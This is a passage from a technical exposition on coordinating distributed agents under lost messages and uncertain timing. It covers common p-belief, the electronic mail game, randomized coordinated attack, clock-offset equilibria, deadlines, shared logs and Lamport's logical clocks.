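The agents could avoid the problem by making silence uninformative. Suppose A always sends at noon if conditions are right, and at one minute past noon B reports whether it has received a message. If the network loses this report, A still assigns a probability of 0.99 to its message having arrived, because B would have sent a report either way. If A receives a report that nothing arrived, it can switch back or try again. This requires clocks that agree well enough for A to know when B's report is due.

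### Why many levels do not help

After 99 messages have arrived in the electronic mail game, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on to 99 levels, that conditions are right. The agents are still not close to common *p*-belief, because the 100th level fails and each agent's decision depends on every level.

Iterated *p*-belief may not be enough, even though it requires an endless list of beliefs. Morris distinguishes it from common *p*-belief because it considers each chain of beliefs separately. For iterated *p*-belief, A must *p*-believe φ, *p*-believe that B *p*-believes φ, *p*-believe that B *p*-believes that A *p*-believes φ, and so on, and the same must hold for the chains starting with B. Common *p*-belief also requires each agent to *p*-believe that the conditions at each level hold together.

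If *p* is 1, the two are the same, because an agent that is certain of each of two things is certain of both together. They can differ when *p* is below 1. Morris gives an example with six equally likely cases, in which φ is true in cases 1, 2 and 3. A cannot tell case 1 from case 2, or case 5 from case 6. B cannot tell cases 1, 3 and 4 apart, or cases 2, 5 and 6. Suppose the true case is 3 and *p* is 0.6. The table shows the three cases that B considers possible.

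| Case | Does A 0.6-believe φ? | Does A 0.6-believe that B 0.6-believes φ? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes |

B assigns probability two thirds to A having each belief, but only one third to A having both. Every separate chain of beliefs holds in case 3, so A and B have iterated 0.6-belief in φ. They do not have common 0.6-belief in φ, because that would require B to 0.6-believe that A has both beliefs at once.

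Morris constructs systems in which a fact is almost always iterated 0.999-belief but never even common 0.501-belief. He uses this kind of system in a game where two agents each gain 9 if both take a risky action, but an agent that takes it alone loses 10. Each agent therefore needs to be at least 10/19, or about 53 per cent, sure that the other will take the action before taking it too. For any *p* below 1, the payoffs can be made almost always iterated *p*-belief, yet neither agent ever takes the risk.

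I don't expect such a large gap in practice, because the construction for 0.999 and 0.501 has about 5 × 10¹³²¹³ states. Morris proves that in a system with a fixed number of states, iterated *p*-belief implies common *q*-belief for any chosen *q* if *p* is close enough to 1. The electronic mail game does not depend on this gap either. Morris shows that for any *p* of at least one half, the players in that game have neither iterated nor common *p*-belief that conditions are right.

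Iterated *p*-belief matters for agents that learn by adjusting to one another. Suppose each agent follows a fixed rule for a long time, then replaces it with the best response to the other's rule, and repeats this indefinitely. Morris proves that the agents keep acting together in exactly those cases where their initial rules are iterated *p*-belief, with *p* as the threshold for acting. In a game like Rubinstein's with a threshold above one half, each round of revision makes the agents wait for roughly one more message. Agents that at first switch after one or two messages could therefore gradually stop switching, without either working through the induction.

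### Success judged beforehand and when acting

Suppose the agents in the electronic mail game must follow a fixed rule: A switches if conditions are right, and B switches if it has received at least one message. When conditions are right, both switch with probability 0.99. Yet if A's first message has had no reply, A assigns a probability of only 0.497 to B having switched. A would then rather not follow the rule, even though it is a good rule when judged beforehand.

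Halpern and Tuttle (1993), in *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*, study probabilistic versions of the generals' problem in which this difference matters. A protocol can be very likely to succeed over all its runs and still sometimes make an agent act when it has good reason to expect failure. A stricter standard requires that whenever an agent acts, success is likely given everything it knows. The one-message protocol meets both standards at 99 per cent, because A learns nothing after sending the message.

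Morris and Shin argue that common *p*-belief is unnecessary if agents can be relied on to follow the rules they are given. They expected this to make coordination easier for computers than for people, since processors usually have no interests of their own. Whether their argument applies to the switching task depends on whether an agent carries out the agreed rule or decides again when no reply comes.

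Agents that do reconsider can still succeed if they share a goal. Morris and Shin change the generals' payoffs so that both generals suffer the same loss when only one attacks. The threshold then falls from M/(M + 1) to M/(2M + 1), which is always below one half, and the induction no longer works if communication is reliable enough.

Something similar happens in the switching task if each of *n* agents cares about the group's total payoff instead of its own. An agent that switches costs the group *c*, but if all the others have switched, it also earns the group *nk*, because every agent starts to earn *k*. So it should switch if the chance that all the others have switched is at least *c*/(*nk*). With two agents, a *c* of 6 and a *k* of 10, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.3. A would then switch without waiting for a reply, even in the electronic mail game.

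This threshold is always below 1/*n*, which is important because of a general result by Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris. For *p* below 1/*n*, Oyama states it as follows. If conditions are right with probability 1 − *d*, then it is common *p*-belief that they are right with probability at least

1 − *d*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *np*).

This holds whatever messages the agents exchange, as long as they start from the same probabilities and at least one of them knows whether conditions are right. With two agents, a *p* of 0.3 and a *d* of 0.01, the bound is 0.9825. So if conditions are nearly always right, agents with a shared goal have an equilibrium in which they nearly always switch, even with a badly designed protocol. They may not choose that equilibrium, since "never switch" can also be an equilibrium.

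### Sending several copies

If 99 per cent is not enough, A can send the message more than once. If the network loses each copy with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that it loses all *n* copies is *qⁿ*. With a *q* of 0.01, two copies reduce the chance of failure to 1 in 10,000, and three to 1 in a million. B still sends no reply. When at least one copy arrives, it is common (1 − *qⁿ*)-belief that conditions are right, so three copies are enough for any *c*/*k* up to 0.999999.

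Repetition is also the best method for two agents on most links. In *Coordination Through Stochastic Channels*, Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum consider agents that start with different values, 0 and 1, and try to end with the same one. In every round, each agent sends the other a message, which the network loses with probability *q*.

The agents can agree in advance that an agent that learns of the difference will choose 1. They then differ only if the network loses the message to the agent that started with 0, which happens with probability *q*. They can instead agree that an agent that learns of the difference will adopt the other's value. They then differ if both messages arrive, because they swap values, or if both are lost. This happens with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

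The first method is better if *q*, the share of messages the network loses, is below one half, and the second is better if it is above. Over *n* rounds, the first method has a failure chance of *qⁿ*, the same as sending *n* copies. If *q* is 0.8, for example, one round of the first method fails 80 per cent of the time and one round of the second fails 68 per cent. Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that no other method does better for two agents.

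All this assumes that messages are lost independently. Suppose the whole link is down 0.5 per cent of the time. If A sends all its copies during an outage, B receives none of them, so A can be at most 99.5 per cent sure that B has the message, however many copies it sends at once. Sending the copies at different times or over different links would help, but only if the failures are independent.

### When an adversary chooses which messages to lose

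In the worst case, the losses follow no known probabilities. An attacker might block particular messages, or an engineer might want a guarantee that covers every possible pattern of failures. Sending more copies then doesn't help, because every copy might be lost. The generals' proof shows that if the agents follow fixed rules and ever switch, some pattern of losses will leave them divided.

The agents can do better by making random choices that the adversary cannot see. Aspnes's *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes a protocol for this by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch. In each of *r* rounds, every agent sends everything it knows to all the others. Each agent starts out either ready to switch or not. If any agent is not ready, none may switch, and if all are ready and every message arrives, all must switch.

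Each agent keeps track of its level, which starts at 0 and rises to 1 when the agent has heard, directly or indirectly, from every other agent. After that, its level is one more than the lowest level it has heard of among the others. One agent picks a secret number, the key, at random from 1 to *r* and includes it in its messages. After the last round, an agent switches if it knows that all are ready, knows the key, and has a level at least as high as the key.

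If every message arrives, all the agents finish at level *r* and switch. If the adversary blocks some messages, their final levels still differ by at most one. Suppose there are two agents and ten rounds, and the adversary lets everything through for six rounds. In the seventh, it delivers only A's message to B, and after that it blocks everything. A finishes at level 6 and B at level 7. If the key is 6 or less, both switch, and if it is 8 or more, neither does. They disagree only if the key is exactly 7, which has a probability of one tenth. For any pattern of losses, the chance of disagreement is at most 1/*r*.

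Varghese and Lynch also proved that no protocol can keep the chance of disagreement below 1/(*r* + 1) under every pattern of losses. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) raises this limit to 1/*r*, so the protocol is the best possible.

We can see why by following the levels. Suppose all the agents are ready, and let *d* be the largest chance of disagreement that a protocol allows.

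- An agent at level 0 has not heard from some other agent, which might not be ready. So it must never switch.
- An agent at level 1 cannot rule out that some other agent is still at level 0 and will certainly stay. If the first agent switched with a probability above *d*, then in that case they would disagree with a probability above *d*. So it switches with a probability of at most *d*.
- By the same reasoning, each further level adds at most *d*. An agent at level *r* therefore switches with a probability of at most *rd*.

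If every message arrives, the agents reach level *r* and must switch for certain, so *rd* is at least 1 and *d* is at least 1/*r*.

Reducing the chance of failure to 1 per cent against an adversary therefore takes 100 rounds. On a link that loses each message independently with a probability of 1 per cent, a single message is enough, and 100 copies would reduce the chance of failure to 1 in 10²⁰⁰. If the adversary has to let at least one message through in every round, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum's lower limit falls to a constant divided by 3ʳ.

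The protocol's guarantee also depends on keeping the key secret. An adversary that could read the key could stop the messages when one agent had reached that level and another was one level below it, so the agents would always disagree.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that an agent's level measures nested knowledge. An agent at level 1 knows which agents are ready, an agent at level 2 knows that everyone knows this, and so on. Unlike in the electronic mail game, finite levels of knowledge are useful here, because each level reduces the risk that the adversary can impose. But this works only if the agents follow the protocol to the end. An agent whose level equals the key cannot rule out that another is one level lower and will stay in the old format. If it reconsidered and stayed in the old format too, any agent one level above it would have the same reason to reconsider.

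## How uncertain timing affects common p-belief

Agents can deal with lost messages by sending more copies, but this does not remove uncertainty about timing. Even when every message arrives, one millisecond of uncertainty about timing can rule out common *p*-belief for every *p* above one half if agents decide for themselves whether to act. This is true although an agent that waits a moment can be nearly certain that the others have caught up.

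### Clocks that start at slightly different moments

*Co-operation and Timing* (Morris 1995) studies *N* agents whose clocks start at random moments, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution over an interval of ε seconds. Each agent sees only its own clock, not the others' clocks or actions. At every moment it decides whether to work. Working costs an agent *c* per second, and every agent receives *k* per second while all of them are working.

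These are the payoffs of the switching task from the discussion of lost messages, with "working" in place of "using the new format". We can treat a clock's start as the moment when an agent's clock reaches the agreed reading for the switch. Working is worthwhile only if the agent assigns a probability of at least *c*/*k* to all the others working.

Morris proves two results:

- If *c*/*k* is at most 1/*N*, there is an equilibrium in which every agent works from the moment its clock starts.
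- If *c*/*k* is above 1/*N*, no agent ever works in any equilibrium, except perhaps at isolated clock readings too brief to affect its payoff.

With two agents and a *c*/*k* of 0.6, neither agent ever works, because 0.6 is more than one half. With a *c*/*k* of 0.3, three agents can work together, because 0.3 is less than one third. If a fourth agent joins, none of the four ever works, because 0.3 is more than one quarter.

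The length of ε makes no difference. Suppose *c* is 6, *k* is 10 and two agents' clocks start at most a millisecond apart. If both agents worked from the start, the earlier one would lose at most 0.006 before the other joined it, and then each would gain 4 per second, yet they still never start. If the clocks started at exactly the same moment, starting at once would be an equilibrium for any *k* greater than *c*.

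How much the agents value the future does not matter either. They cannot see one another, so an agent cannot get the others to start earlier by starting earlier itself. It therefore has no reason to accept a small loss now for the sake of later gains.

### Why nobody wants to start

To prove the negative result, suppose agents work in some equilibrium, and let *m* be the earliest clock reading at which any of them works. Consider an agent whose clock reads *m*. The others do not work before their own clocks read *m*, so they can all be working only if this agent's clock started last. Each agent's clock is equally likely to have started last, so the probability that the others are all working is at most 1/*N*.

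That is less than *c*/*k*, so the agent does better not to work. The probability changes smoothly with the clock reading, so the agent also does better not to work for a short time after *m*. This is true of every agent, so the earliest reading at which anyone works must be later than *m*, which is a contradiction.

Suppose two agents, A and B, both plan to start when their own clocks read 10 seconds. Let ε be one second, with the starting moments spread evenly over that second, and let *c*/*k* be 0.6. When A's clock reads 10, A assigns probability 0.5 to B having started. This probability reaches 0.6 when A's clock reads about 10.11, so A prefers to start then. B reasons the same way. But if each expects the other to start at 10.11, each prefers to start at 10.21, and so on without end.

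Giving one agent a clock that usually starts early does not help. Suppose each of *N* agents chooses a clock reading at which to begin working. Exactly one agent will be the last to begin, so the agents' chances of being last add up to 1, and at least one agent has a chance of 1/*N* or less. When that agent is due to begin, it thinks the others are too unlikely to all be working already, so it prefers to wait.

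Ariel Rubinstein, who devised the electronic mail game, argued that real people with many levels of knowledge will behave as if they had common knowledge. Morris finds this unconvincing here. Suppose the agents decide, after some time, to act as if it were common knowledge that all the clocks have started. Each agent would still assign a probability of 1/*N* to being the last to do so, and in a large group this is too low to make working worthwhile.

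### When a message triggers the switch

The same difficulty arises if the agents start when they receive news instead of at a set clock time. Morris and Shin show this with two generals and a message that arrives either at once or after ε seconds, with equal probability. In the switching task, suppose A learns that conditions are right and sends B such a message. Their clocks are not synchronised, and *c*/*k* is above one half. A plans to switch *x* seconds after sending the message, and B plans to switch *y* seconds after receiving it.

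At *y* seconds after sending the message, A believes with probability one half that B has switched. That is too low, so A waits another ε seconds, by which time B must have switched. So *x* has to equal *y* + ε.

B cannot tell whether A sent the message just before it arrived or ε seconds earlier. When *x* − ε seconds have passed since the message arrived, B assigns probability one half to A having switched. B therefore waits until *x* seconds have passed, so *y* must equal *x*. The two equations cannot both hold, so neither agent ever switches. If A switched on sending the message and B on receiving it, they would switch at most ε seconds apart.

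A shared clock alone does not solve this problem. Morris sketches a version in which all the agents can read the true time, conditions become right at a random moment, and each agent hears about it within ε seconds. If conditions are likely enough to be right by some fixed time, there may be an equilibrium in which everyone starts then, regardless of what they have heard. But a large group of *N* agents cannot use the news to decide when to start, because each agent assigns a probability of about 1/*N* to having heard last.

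### ε-common knowledge without common p-belief

In Morris's model, the agents can have ε-common knowledge of a fact that never becomes common *p*-belief. Let S be the fact that all the clocks have started, and F the fact that at least one clock reads ε or more.

S becomes ε-common knowledge as soon as the first clock reads ε. All the clocks start within ε seconds of one another, so once one clock reads ε, all the others have started. F therefore implies S. An agent whose own clock reads ε knows F, and therefore S. Every other clock reaches ε at most ε seconds after the first one does. So whenever F is true, every agent knows both F and S at some point in a window of ε seconds around that moment. By Halpern and Moses's induction rule, S is then ε-common knowledge whenever F is true.

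Common *p*-belief of S is different because an agent whose clock has just started assigns probability 1/*N* to all the other clocks having started. If *p* is above 1/*N*, the agent must wait a further time δ before it *p*-believes S, so everyone *p*-believes S only when every clock reads at least δ.

When an agent's clock reads exactly δ, the agent again assigns a probability of 1/*N* to the event that all the other clocks read at least δ. So it has to wait another δ before it *p*-believes that everyone *p*-believes S. Each level takes another δ, and common *p*-belief requires infinitely many levels, so the agents never reach it.

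For two agents with evenly spread starting moments, δ is

ε(1 − √(2(1 − *p*))).

The table shows what this means if ε is one second.

| Required probability *p* | Extra time for each level, in seconds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.11 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

Each level of certainty adds a delay of ε, just as each level of knowledge did for R2 and D2. Lowering *p* shortens the delay per level, but the delay disappears only when *p* falls to one half. S is then common *p*-belief as soon as both clocks have started.

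The one-message protocol for lossy networks is the opposite case. When A's message arrives, the agents have common 0.99-belief that conditions are right, but by Halpern and Moses's Theorem 9 they cannot have ε-common knowledge of this. So neither approximation of common knowledge implies the other, even if we require only 51 per cent belief or allow a window of any length.

With ε-common knowledge, the agents can act within ε of one another. Here, they could all follow the rule "start when your clock reads ε". But common *p*-belief determines whether agents that can change their minds would want to follow such a rule. If *c*/*k* is above 1/*N*, each agent would prefer to start slightly later than the rule requires.

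This also affects the method of switching at an agreed clock reading, which works for agents that obey the instruction. Agents that weigh their own losses at each moment are in the position Morris describes, and better clocks will not make them switch.

### Shared goals and binding rules

This result does not apply to agents that share a goal. Suppose each agent cares about the group's total payoff and does not discount later payoffs. Suppose also that one agent's clock has just started, and that all the others work from the moment their own clocks start.

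As in the case of lost messages, the agent's work costs the group *c* per second but earns it *Nk* if all the others are working. The chance of that is 1/*N*, so the group's expected gain per second is

*N* × *k* × 1/*N* − *c* = *k* − *c*.

This is positive whenever *k* is greater than *c*, which is the condition for the switch to be worthwhile. The probability that the others are working only rises as time passes, so the agent should start at once and keep working. Starting at once is therefore an equilibrium for a group of any size and for any ε.

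Suppose there are four agents, *c* is 3 and *k* is 10. An agent that cares only about its own payoff expects to gain 10/4 − 3, or −0.5 per second, by starting at once, so it waits. If it cares about the total payoff, it expects to gain 7 per second. However, "never work" is still an equilibrium, so the agents need some reason to expect one another to start.

Commitment to a protocol has a similar effect. Morris notes that an agent would like to commit beforehand to working early, even though it may briefly work alone. With two agents, one commitment is enough if the other agent knows of it. If *c*/*k* is 0.6, ε is one second, and B knows that A will work from the moment A's clock starts, B will join when its own clock reads 0.11 seconds.

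In larger groups, nearly everyone may have to be committed. Suppose some agents are committed, meaning that they always work from the moment their clocks start, and the rest are free agents. When a free agent's clock reads ε, it is certain that all the committed agents are working and is unsure only about the other free agents. Morris's proof then applies to the free agents alone. They can work in equilibrium if *c*/*k* is at most 1 divided by the number of free agents, and otherwise they never do. A group of 100 can therefore include at most one free agent if *c*/*k* is 0.6, and at most three if it is 0.3.

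If developers commit every agent to the protocol, each agent loses at most *c*ε, and only during the window.

### Undated messages

Timing can prevent common *p*-belief even when the agents share a perfect clock and both know the fact. *Communication, Timing, and Common Learning* (Steiner and Stewart, 2010) studies two agents who learn a fact at different times. Suppose a backup is equally likely to be usable or unusable. B knows which from the start, and A finds out later, with, say, a 10 per cent chance in each period.

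If the agents do not communicate, they only need to wait. After 44 periods, B is 99 per cent sure that A has found out. If A has in fact found out, the state of the backup is then common 0.99-belief.

Now suppose that A sends B an undated message as soon as it finds out. The message takes one or two periods to arrive, with equal probability. Although B already knows about the backup, its expectation of the message makes common *p*-belief impossible for any *p* above about 0.53, however long the agents wait.

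Suppose A finds out in period 10. If the message takes two periods, B receives it in period 12 and believes with probability of about 0.47 that A found out in period 11. If the message takes one period, B receives it in period 11, but A believes with probability 0.5 that B receives it in period 12. Either way, one agent thinks there is a roughly even chance that the other got its news a period later than it really did.

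From there, repeating the same reasoning leads to cases in later and later periods, and eventually to one in which B has not yet received a message. In that case, B gives a probability of about 0.85 that A has not found out, no matter how much time has passed. If A has not found out, A gives a probability of only one half that the backup is usable. At every step, one of the agents gives a probability of at least 0.47 to the next case in the chain. If *p* is above 0.53, a *p*-evident event therefore cannot include one case in the chain and leave out the next, because an agent cannot give more than 0.53 to the event and at least 0.47 to a case outside it.

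### Fast and slow communication

This failure depends on how B interprets silence. If B has heard nothing for a long time, either A has been slow to find out or the message has been slow to arrive. Steiner and Stewart call communication fast, relative to learning, if B always retains substantial doubt about whether A has found out. They call it slow if B becomes nearly certain that A has found out and the message is still on its way.

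Suppose A has a 10 per cent chance of finding out in each period, and a message on its way has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in each period. After a long silence, B assigns a probability of only about 0.2 to A having found out, so communication is fast. If we swap the two rates, this probability approaches 1, and communication is slow.

Steiner and Stewart prove that if communication is fast, undated messages always prevent common *p*-belief for some *p* below 1. If communication is slow, common *p*-belief arises for every *p* below 1, given enough time, because B eventually becomes confident that A knows, even without a message.

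A network that sometimes loses messages counts as slow, so in this setting it does less harm to common p-belief than a reliable one. Suppose the network permanently loses 1 per cent of messages. If B has heard nothing from A after 100 periods, it is far more likely that the network lost A's message than that A has still not found out. B is then more than 99 per cent sure that A has found out.

In the switching task, B learns about conditions only from A. Steiner and Stewart show that undated messages with varying delays then prevent common *p*-belief, whether communication is fast or slow. This holds even if A sends just one message and the network never loses messages.

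### What a date changes

If A dates its message, B knows when A sent it. If the message takes one or two periods to arrive, the agents have full common knowledge of it two periods after that date, as R2 and D2 did with a dated message and a shared clock.

Dates also help when delays have no limit. Suppose an undelivered message arrives with probability one half in each period. Seven periods after sending it, A is 99.2 per cent sure that B has it. If it has arrived, B can read the date and work out how sure A is, so the message is then common 0.99-belief. But by Halpern and Moses's Theorem 11, it cannot be ε-common knowledge for any ε, because delivery could take longer than any fixed window.

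Steiner and Stewart prove more generally that common *p*-belief survives communication if every message carries a date and the exchange is sure to end. The sender of the last message expects no reply, so silence does not make it doubt that the message arrived. The recipient knows how long the sender has waited and therefore how confident the sender is.

If the agents keep confirming each other's messages forever, dates are not always enough. An agent that has waited a long time for a reply has to judge whether its own message or the reply is late. If each message in transit has a one-half chance of arriving in each period, the probability that the agent's message has still not arrived after *T* periods of silence is 1/(*T* + 1). After 99 periods, this is 1 per cent, so the agent becomes confident that its message has arrived even without a reply.

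The answer changes if delays have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that very long delays are relatively common. A long silence then usually comes from one exceptionally long delay, which is about as likely to have held up the message as the reply. The agent's doubt about whether its message has arrived therefore stays near one half however long it waits. Common *p*-belief fails in the same way as in the electronic mail game, even if every message contains everything its sender knows.

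Gonczarowski and Moses point out that event-based common knowledge arises in all of Steiner and Stewart's settings, as long as the agents send at least one message that is sure to arrive. But the agents have this knowledge at different times, so if they must act in the same period, they still need common *p*-belief in that period.

### A deadline instead of a common moment

Agents that only have to act by a deadline can use a weaker form of common *p*-belief. *Efficient Dynamic Coordination with Individual Learning* (Dasgupta, Steiner and Stewart, 2007) defines asynchronous common *p*-belief, which lets the agents hold the required beliefs at different times. Each agent must *p*-believe the fact at some point before the deadline. Each must also at some point *p*-believe that the other will *p*-believe it before the deadline, and so on.

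In Morris's clock model, once an agent's own clock reads ε, it is certain that all the clocks have started, and everyone knows in advance that this will happen. If the deadline leaves enough time, the agents therefore have asynchronous common *p*-belief for every *p*, although they never have ordinary common *p*-belief for any *p* above 1/*N*.

Dasgupta and colleagues apply the idea to agents that are unsure whether a joint project is worthwhile. Suppose two agents have a fixed number of rounds in which to switch to a new format. They cannot switch back, and neither can see whether the other has switched. Let θ be the spare capacity of the storage they share. If θ is zero or less, the new format fails. If θ is between 0 and 1, it succeeds only if both agents switch by the last round. If θ is 1 or more, it succeeds even for an agent that switches alone. In each round, each agent makes its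 own noisy measurement of θ, and over time its estimate becomes as accurate as we like.

An agent gains *b* if it switches and the new format succeeds, and loses *c* if it fails. Both amounts shrink the longer the agent waits. The agent should therefore switch only if it gives success a probability of at least *c*/(*b* + *c*). If *b* is 4 and *c* is 6, the threshold is 0.6. If each round of waiting reduces the payoffs by 10 per cent, an agent that is more than 96 per cent sure of success should switch immediately, because even perfect information in the next round would not be worth the delay.

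### Why the same-time version fails

Suppose first that, unless θ is 1 or more, the new format succeeds only if both agents switch in the last round. Their estimates of θ are very accurate by then, but Dasgupta and colleagues show that for any threshold above one half and any true θ below 1, the switch almost always fails if there are enough rounds.

Let σ be the typical error of an agent's estimate in that round. An agent needs an estimate of at least 0.25σ to be 60 per cent sure that θ is above zero. It needs an estimate 0.36σ higher than that to be 60 per cent sure that the other agent's estimate is also at least 0.25σ. Each further level adds another 0.36σ, so no estimate is high enough for all of them. Better measurements reduce σ but do not change the number of levels.

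As with two clocks, the reason is that an agent whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off for switching assigns a probability of only one half to the other agent's estimate being above it. *Coordination, timing and common knowledge* (Morris, 2014) describes the general analogy, in which timing problems affect coordination over time in much the same way as imperfect information affects coordination in a single round.

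### Why the deadline version succeeds

If the agents can switch in different rounds, the result reverses. For any θ above zero, both agents almost certainly switch by the deadline if there are enough rounds. If their measurements are also very accurate, they almost always switch in the first round.

An agent now has to be confident only once, because it cannot switch back. Suppose it switches when it is 97 per cent sure that θ is at least some level, and θ is exactly at that level. In any one round, random errors have a 3 per cent chance of making the agent this confident. Its estimates are nearly independent in rounds that are far enough apart. Over 152 such rounds, the agent has about a 99 per cent chance of being this confident at least once.

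So each agent can rely on the other to become confident eventually. An agent that is nearly sure θ is at least 1 will switch whatever the other does. An agent that thinks θ may be slightly below 1 can then expect the other to become confident enough to switch before the deadline, so it switches too. This makes it safe to switch at a slightly lower θ, and the argument continues down to zero. The agents therefore do not need to choose between an equilibrium in which they switch and one in which they never do.

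The number of rounds required may be very large. Estimates in two rounds are nearly independent only if the agent collects many times more information between them than it had before, so 152 rounds could require an enormous number of measurements. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that some number of rounds is enough, but they don't show that the number is realistic. An agent that switches when it is 97 per cent sure that conditions are good will also sometimes switch when they are bad, and it cannot undo the switch.

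The result also depends on which action is permanent. If the new format succeeded only when both agents used it in every round, the switch would always fail for θ below 1. The published version, *Dynamic coordination with individual learning* (Dasgupta, Steiner and Stewart, 2012), summarises the condition for success as payoffs that are sufficiently tolerant of agents acting at different times.

Morris's agents do not have such payoffs, because they lose *c* for every moment they work without the others. In the deadline game, an agent that switches early loses nothing as long as the other follows in time. The switching task resembles the deadline game if every agent can safely read and write both formats. If records are damaged while the agents use different formats, the task resembles Morris's game, and a generous deadline does not help.

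### Seeing what the others do

People and firms coordinate even though their information is never perfectly matched. Morris concludes from this and his theorem that the ability to observe and respond to others' actions must be what makes coordination possible.

The problem changes if B can observe A's action. Suppose B sees within 0.2 seconds that A has switched, and then switches too. With *c* at 6 and *k* at 10, A loses at most 1.2 while it waits for B, then gains 4 per second and recovers the loss in 0.3 seconds. Switching benefits A even though A is certain that B has not yet switched. A's action now causes B's, so A need not follow the rule that an agent should act only if the others are probably acting already.

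*Dynamic Coordination Games* (Gale, 1995) studies this kind of response in groups. For a group of a given size, every equilibrium approaches the best outcome as the time between opportunities to act becomes very short. But if that time is fixed, the delay in some equilibria grows in proportion to the number of agents. If agents can react once a second, for example, a group of 100 might take ten times as long to start as a group of ten.

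Observation is less reliable when agents are also unsure whether the joint action is worthwhile. In *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games* (Park, Touri and Vasconcelos, 2026), agents can join at once, or wait to see who has joined and receive a smaller payoff. The option to wait can improve coordination in that model. In *Delay and Learning in Coordination* (Chamley and Zhou, 2022), however, agents that wait learn only whether the number of early movers exceeded some threshold. If the penalty for waiting is small, the option to wait leads to less coordination than if everyone had to decide at once.

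This seems to conflict with Gale's result that short periods help. The difference is probably due to group size. Chamley and Zhou assume so many agents that no single one can affect what the others see. An agent that switches early then bears the risk without prompting anyone to follow, so it has more reason to wait. In a small group, each agent can see the others individually, and one early switch can prompt the rest to follow.

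Morris's conclusion is therefore too strong if it means that nothing except observation can restore coordination. Agents with a shared goal or binding rules can start together without seeing one another, and so can agents that share an accurate clock and date their messages. But observation is the most promising remedy for agents that pursue their own payoffs and have only approximate clocks, especially in small groups.

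If A's new format is visible in everything it writes, lost messages matter less than they would with a single announcement, because each record gives B another chance to notice the change. The main difficulty is that B always sees A's behaviour slightly late. If A can switch back when B seems not to be following, B may switch to the new format just as A switches back. A has to stay in the new format for longer than B could take to notice and respond, and A can work out how long that is only if B's response time has a known limit.

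## Coordinating through a shared log

Agents can agree on the order of events even when they cannot agree on the time. If the switching task depends only on order, an agent that learns of the switch late causes no damage, as long as everything else it does is delayed by the same amount.

A shared log provides such an order. It is a numbered list that every agent reads in the same order. Agents can add entries but can't change existing ones. Suppose every request to the service becomes an entry, and each agent keeps its own copy of the data, which it updates by processing the entries in order. If the agents start with identical copies and follow the same deterministic rules, their copies will match after each entry. Two agents may reach entry 500 a minute apart, but each will have the same data at that point. Engineers call this arrangement a replicated log.

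### Switching after entry 812

When A learns that conditions are right, it adds the instruction "use the new format for every entry after this one" to the log as entry 812. No agent can reach entry 813 without first reading entry 812, so every agent handles entry 813 in the new format, however late it reads the log.

Suppose the log grows by 100 entries a second and B is 40 seconds behind A. When A is handling entry 4,812 in the new format, B is still handling entry 812 in the old one. A and B nevertheless use the same format for any given entry.

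This is timestamped common knowledge, with each agent's position in the log as its clock. Let T be position 812, and let Φ be the fact that entry 812 is the instruction to switch. Entries never change, so Φ holds throughout the run. Every agent knows Φ when its position is 812, so by the induction rule Φ is timestamped common knowledge. With ordinary clocks, A had to choose a clock reading late enough for the slowest message to arrive before it. With log positions, A doesn't have to allow for delays, because an agent reaches position 812 only by reading entry 812.

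Halpern and Moses observe that when processors get all their knowledge from a shared memory, anything one of them knows is common knowledge. This doesn't hold in real time for agents reading a log, because at any given moment they have read different amounts of it. It does hold at each position in the log, since every agent that reaches entry 812 can know whatever any other agent can learn from the first 812 entries.

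The log is useful even if messages may be lost. An agent that loses its connection to the log before entry 812 never switches, but it never handles a later entry in the old format either. This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because the log does not guarantee that every agent will switch. It guarantees only that no agent handles an entry after 812 without switching first, which is enough to protect the data.

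Two things can still go wrong. First, an agent does not know which position its new entry will get. Suppose entries contain finished records, and B has read only as far as entry 805 when it writes one in the old format. Other agents add entries before B's record is added, so it becomes entry 815. B can guard against this by including in the entry how far it had read. Every agent that reaches entry 815 then sees that B had not read entry 812, and skips the record. When B reaches entry 815, it also skips the record, then resubmits it in the new format.

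Second, agents may affect one another outside the log. If A at position 4,812 and B at position 812 write to the same stored data, as the servers in Google's database did, they can damage each other's records. Direct messages between agents cause a similar problem, which logical clocks can solve.

### Logical clocks

Leslie Lamport introduced logical clocks in 1978. They number events in a way that respects cause and effect, without measuring time. One event happens before another, in Lamport's sense, in three cases:

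- The same agent takes part in both, and the first comes earlier in its history.
- The first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

If neither event happens before the other, the agents cannot work out from their histories which came first.

In Lamport's method, each agent keeps a counter and adds 1 to it at every event. Each message includes the sender's counter value. When an agent receives a message, it sets its own counter to 1 more than the larger of the two values. For example, if A sends a message when its counter is at 7 and B receives it when B's counter is at 3, B sets its counter to 8.

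*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* proves that listing all events in the order of their readings gives a run that could have happened, in which every agent has the same history as in the real run. This order keeps each agent's own events in sequence and puts the sending of each message before its receipt, which is all the agents can observe about the order. An event at reading 4 did not necessarily happen before one at reading 9, so the readings do not show which events are related. Vector clocks do show this, but each reading must include a separate number for every agent.

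Lamport's counters can jump a long way when a message arrives. Gil Neiger and Sam Toueg, and independently Jennifer Welch, proposed a method that avoids these jumps by delaying messages. Each agent's clock advances at its own pace. If a message was sent at a later clock reading than the receiver's, the receiver holds the message until its own clock has passed that reading.

These clocks can be ordinary machine clocks. If A's clock is 0.05 seconds ahead of B's and a message from A takes 0.01 seconds, B holds it for another 0.04 seconds. Such delays are rare when clocks are closely synchronised. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* mentions a computer whose clock was off by an estimated 289 microseconds, less than a tenth of the round-trip time to other machines on the same local network.

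A log position is also a logical clock if agents communicate only through the log. An agent adds an entry when its position is below the entry's number, and the others read the entry when their positions reach that number. Agents that also send direct messages can attach their log positions to those messages. If A sends B a message from position 4,812, B holds it until B has read up to that position, so B never acts on a message sent from a later position than its own.

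### Snapshots that could have happened

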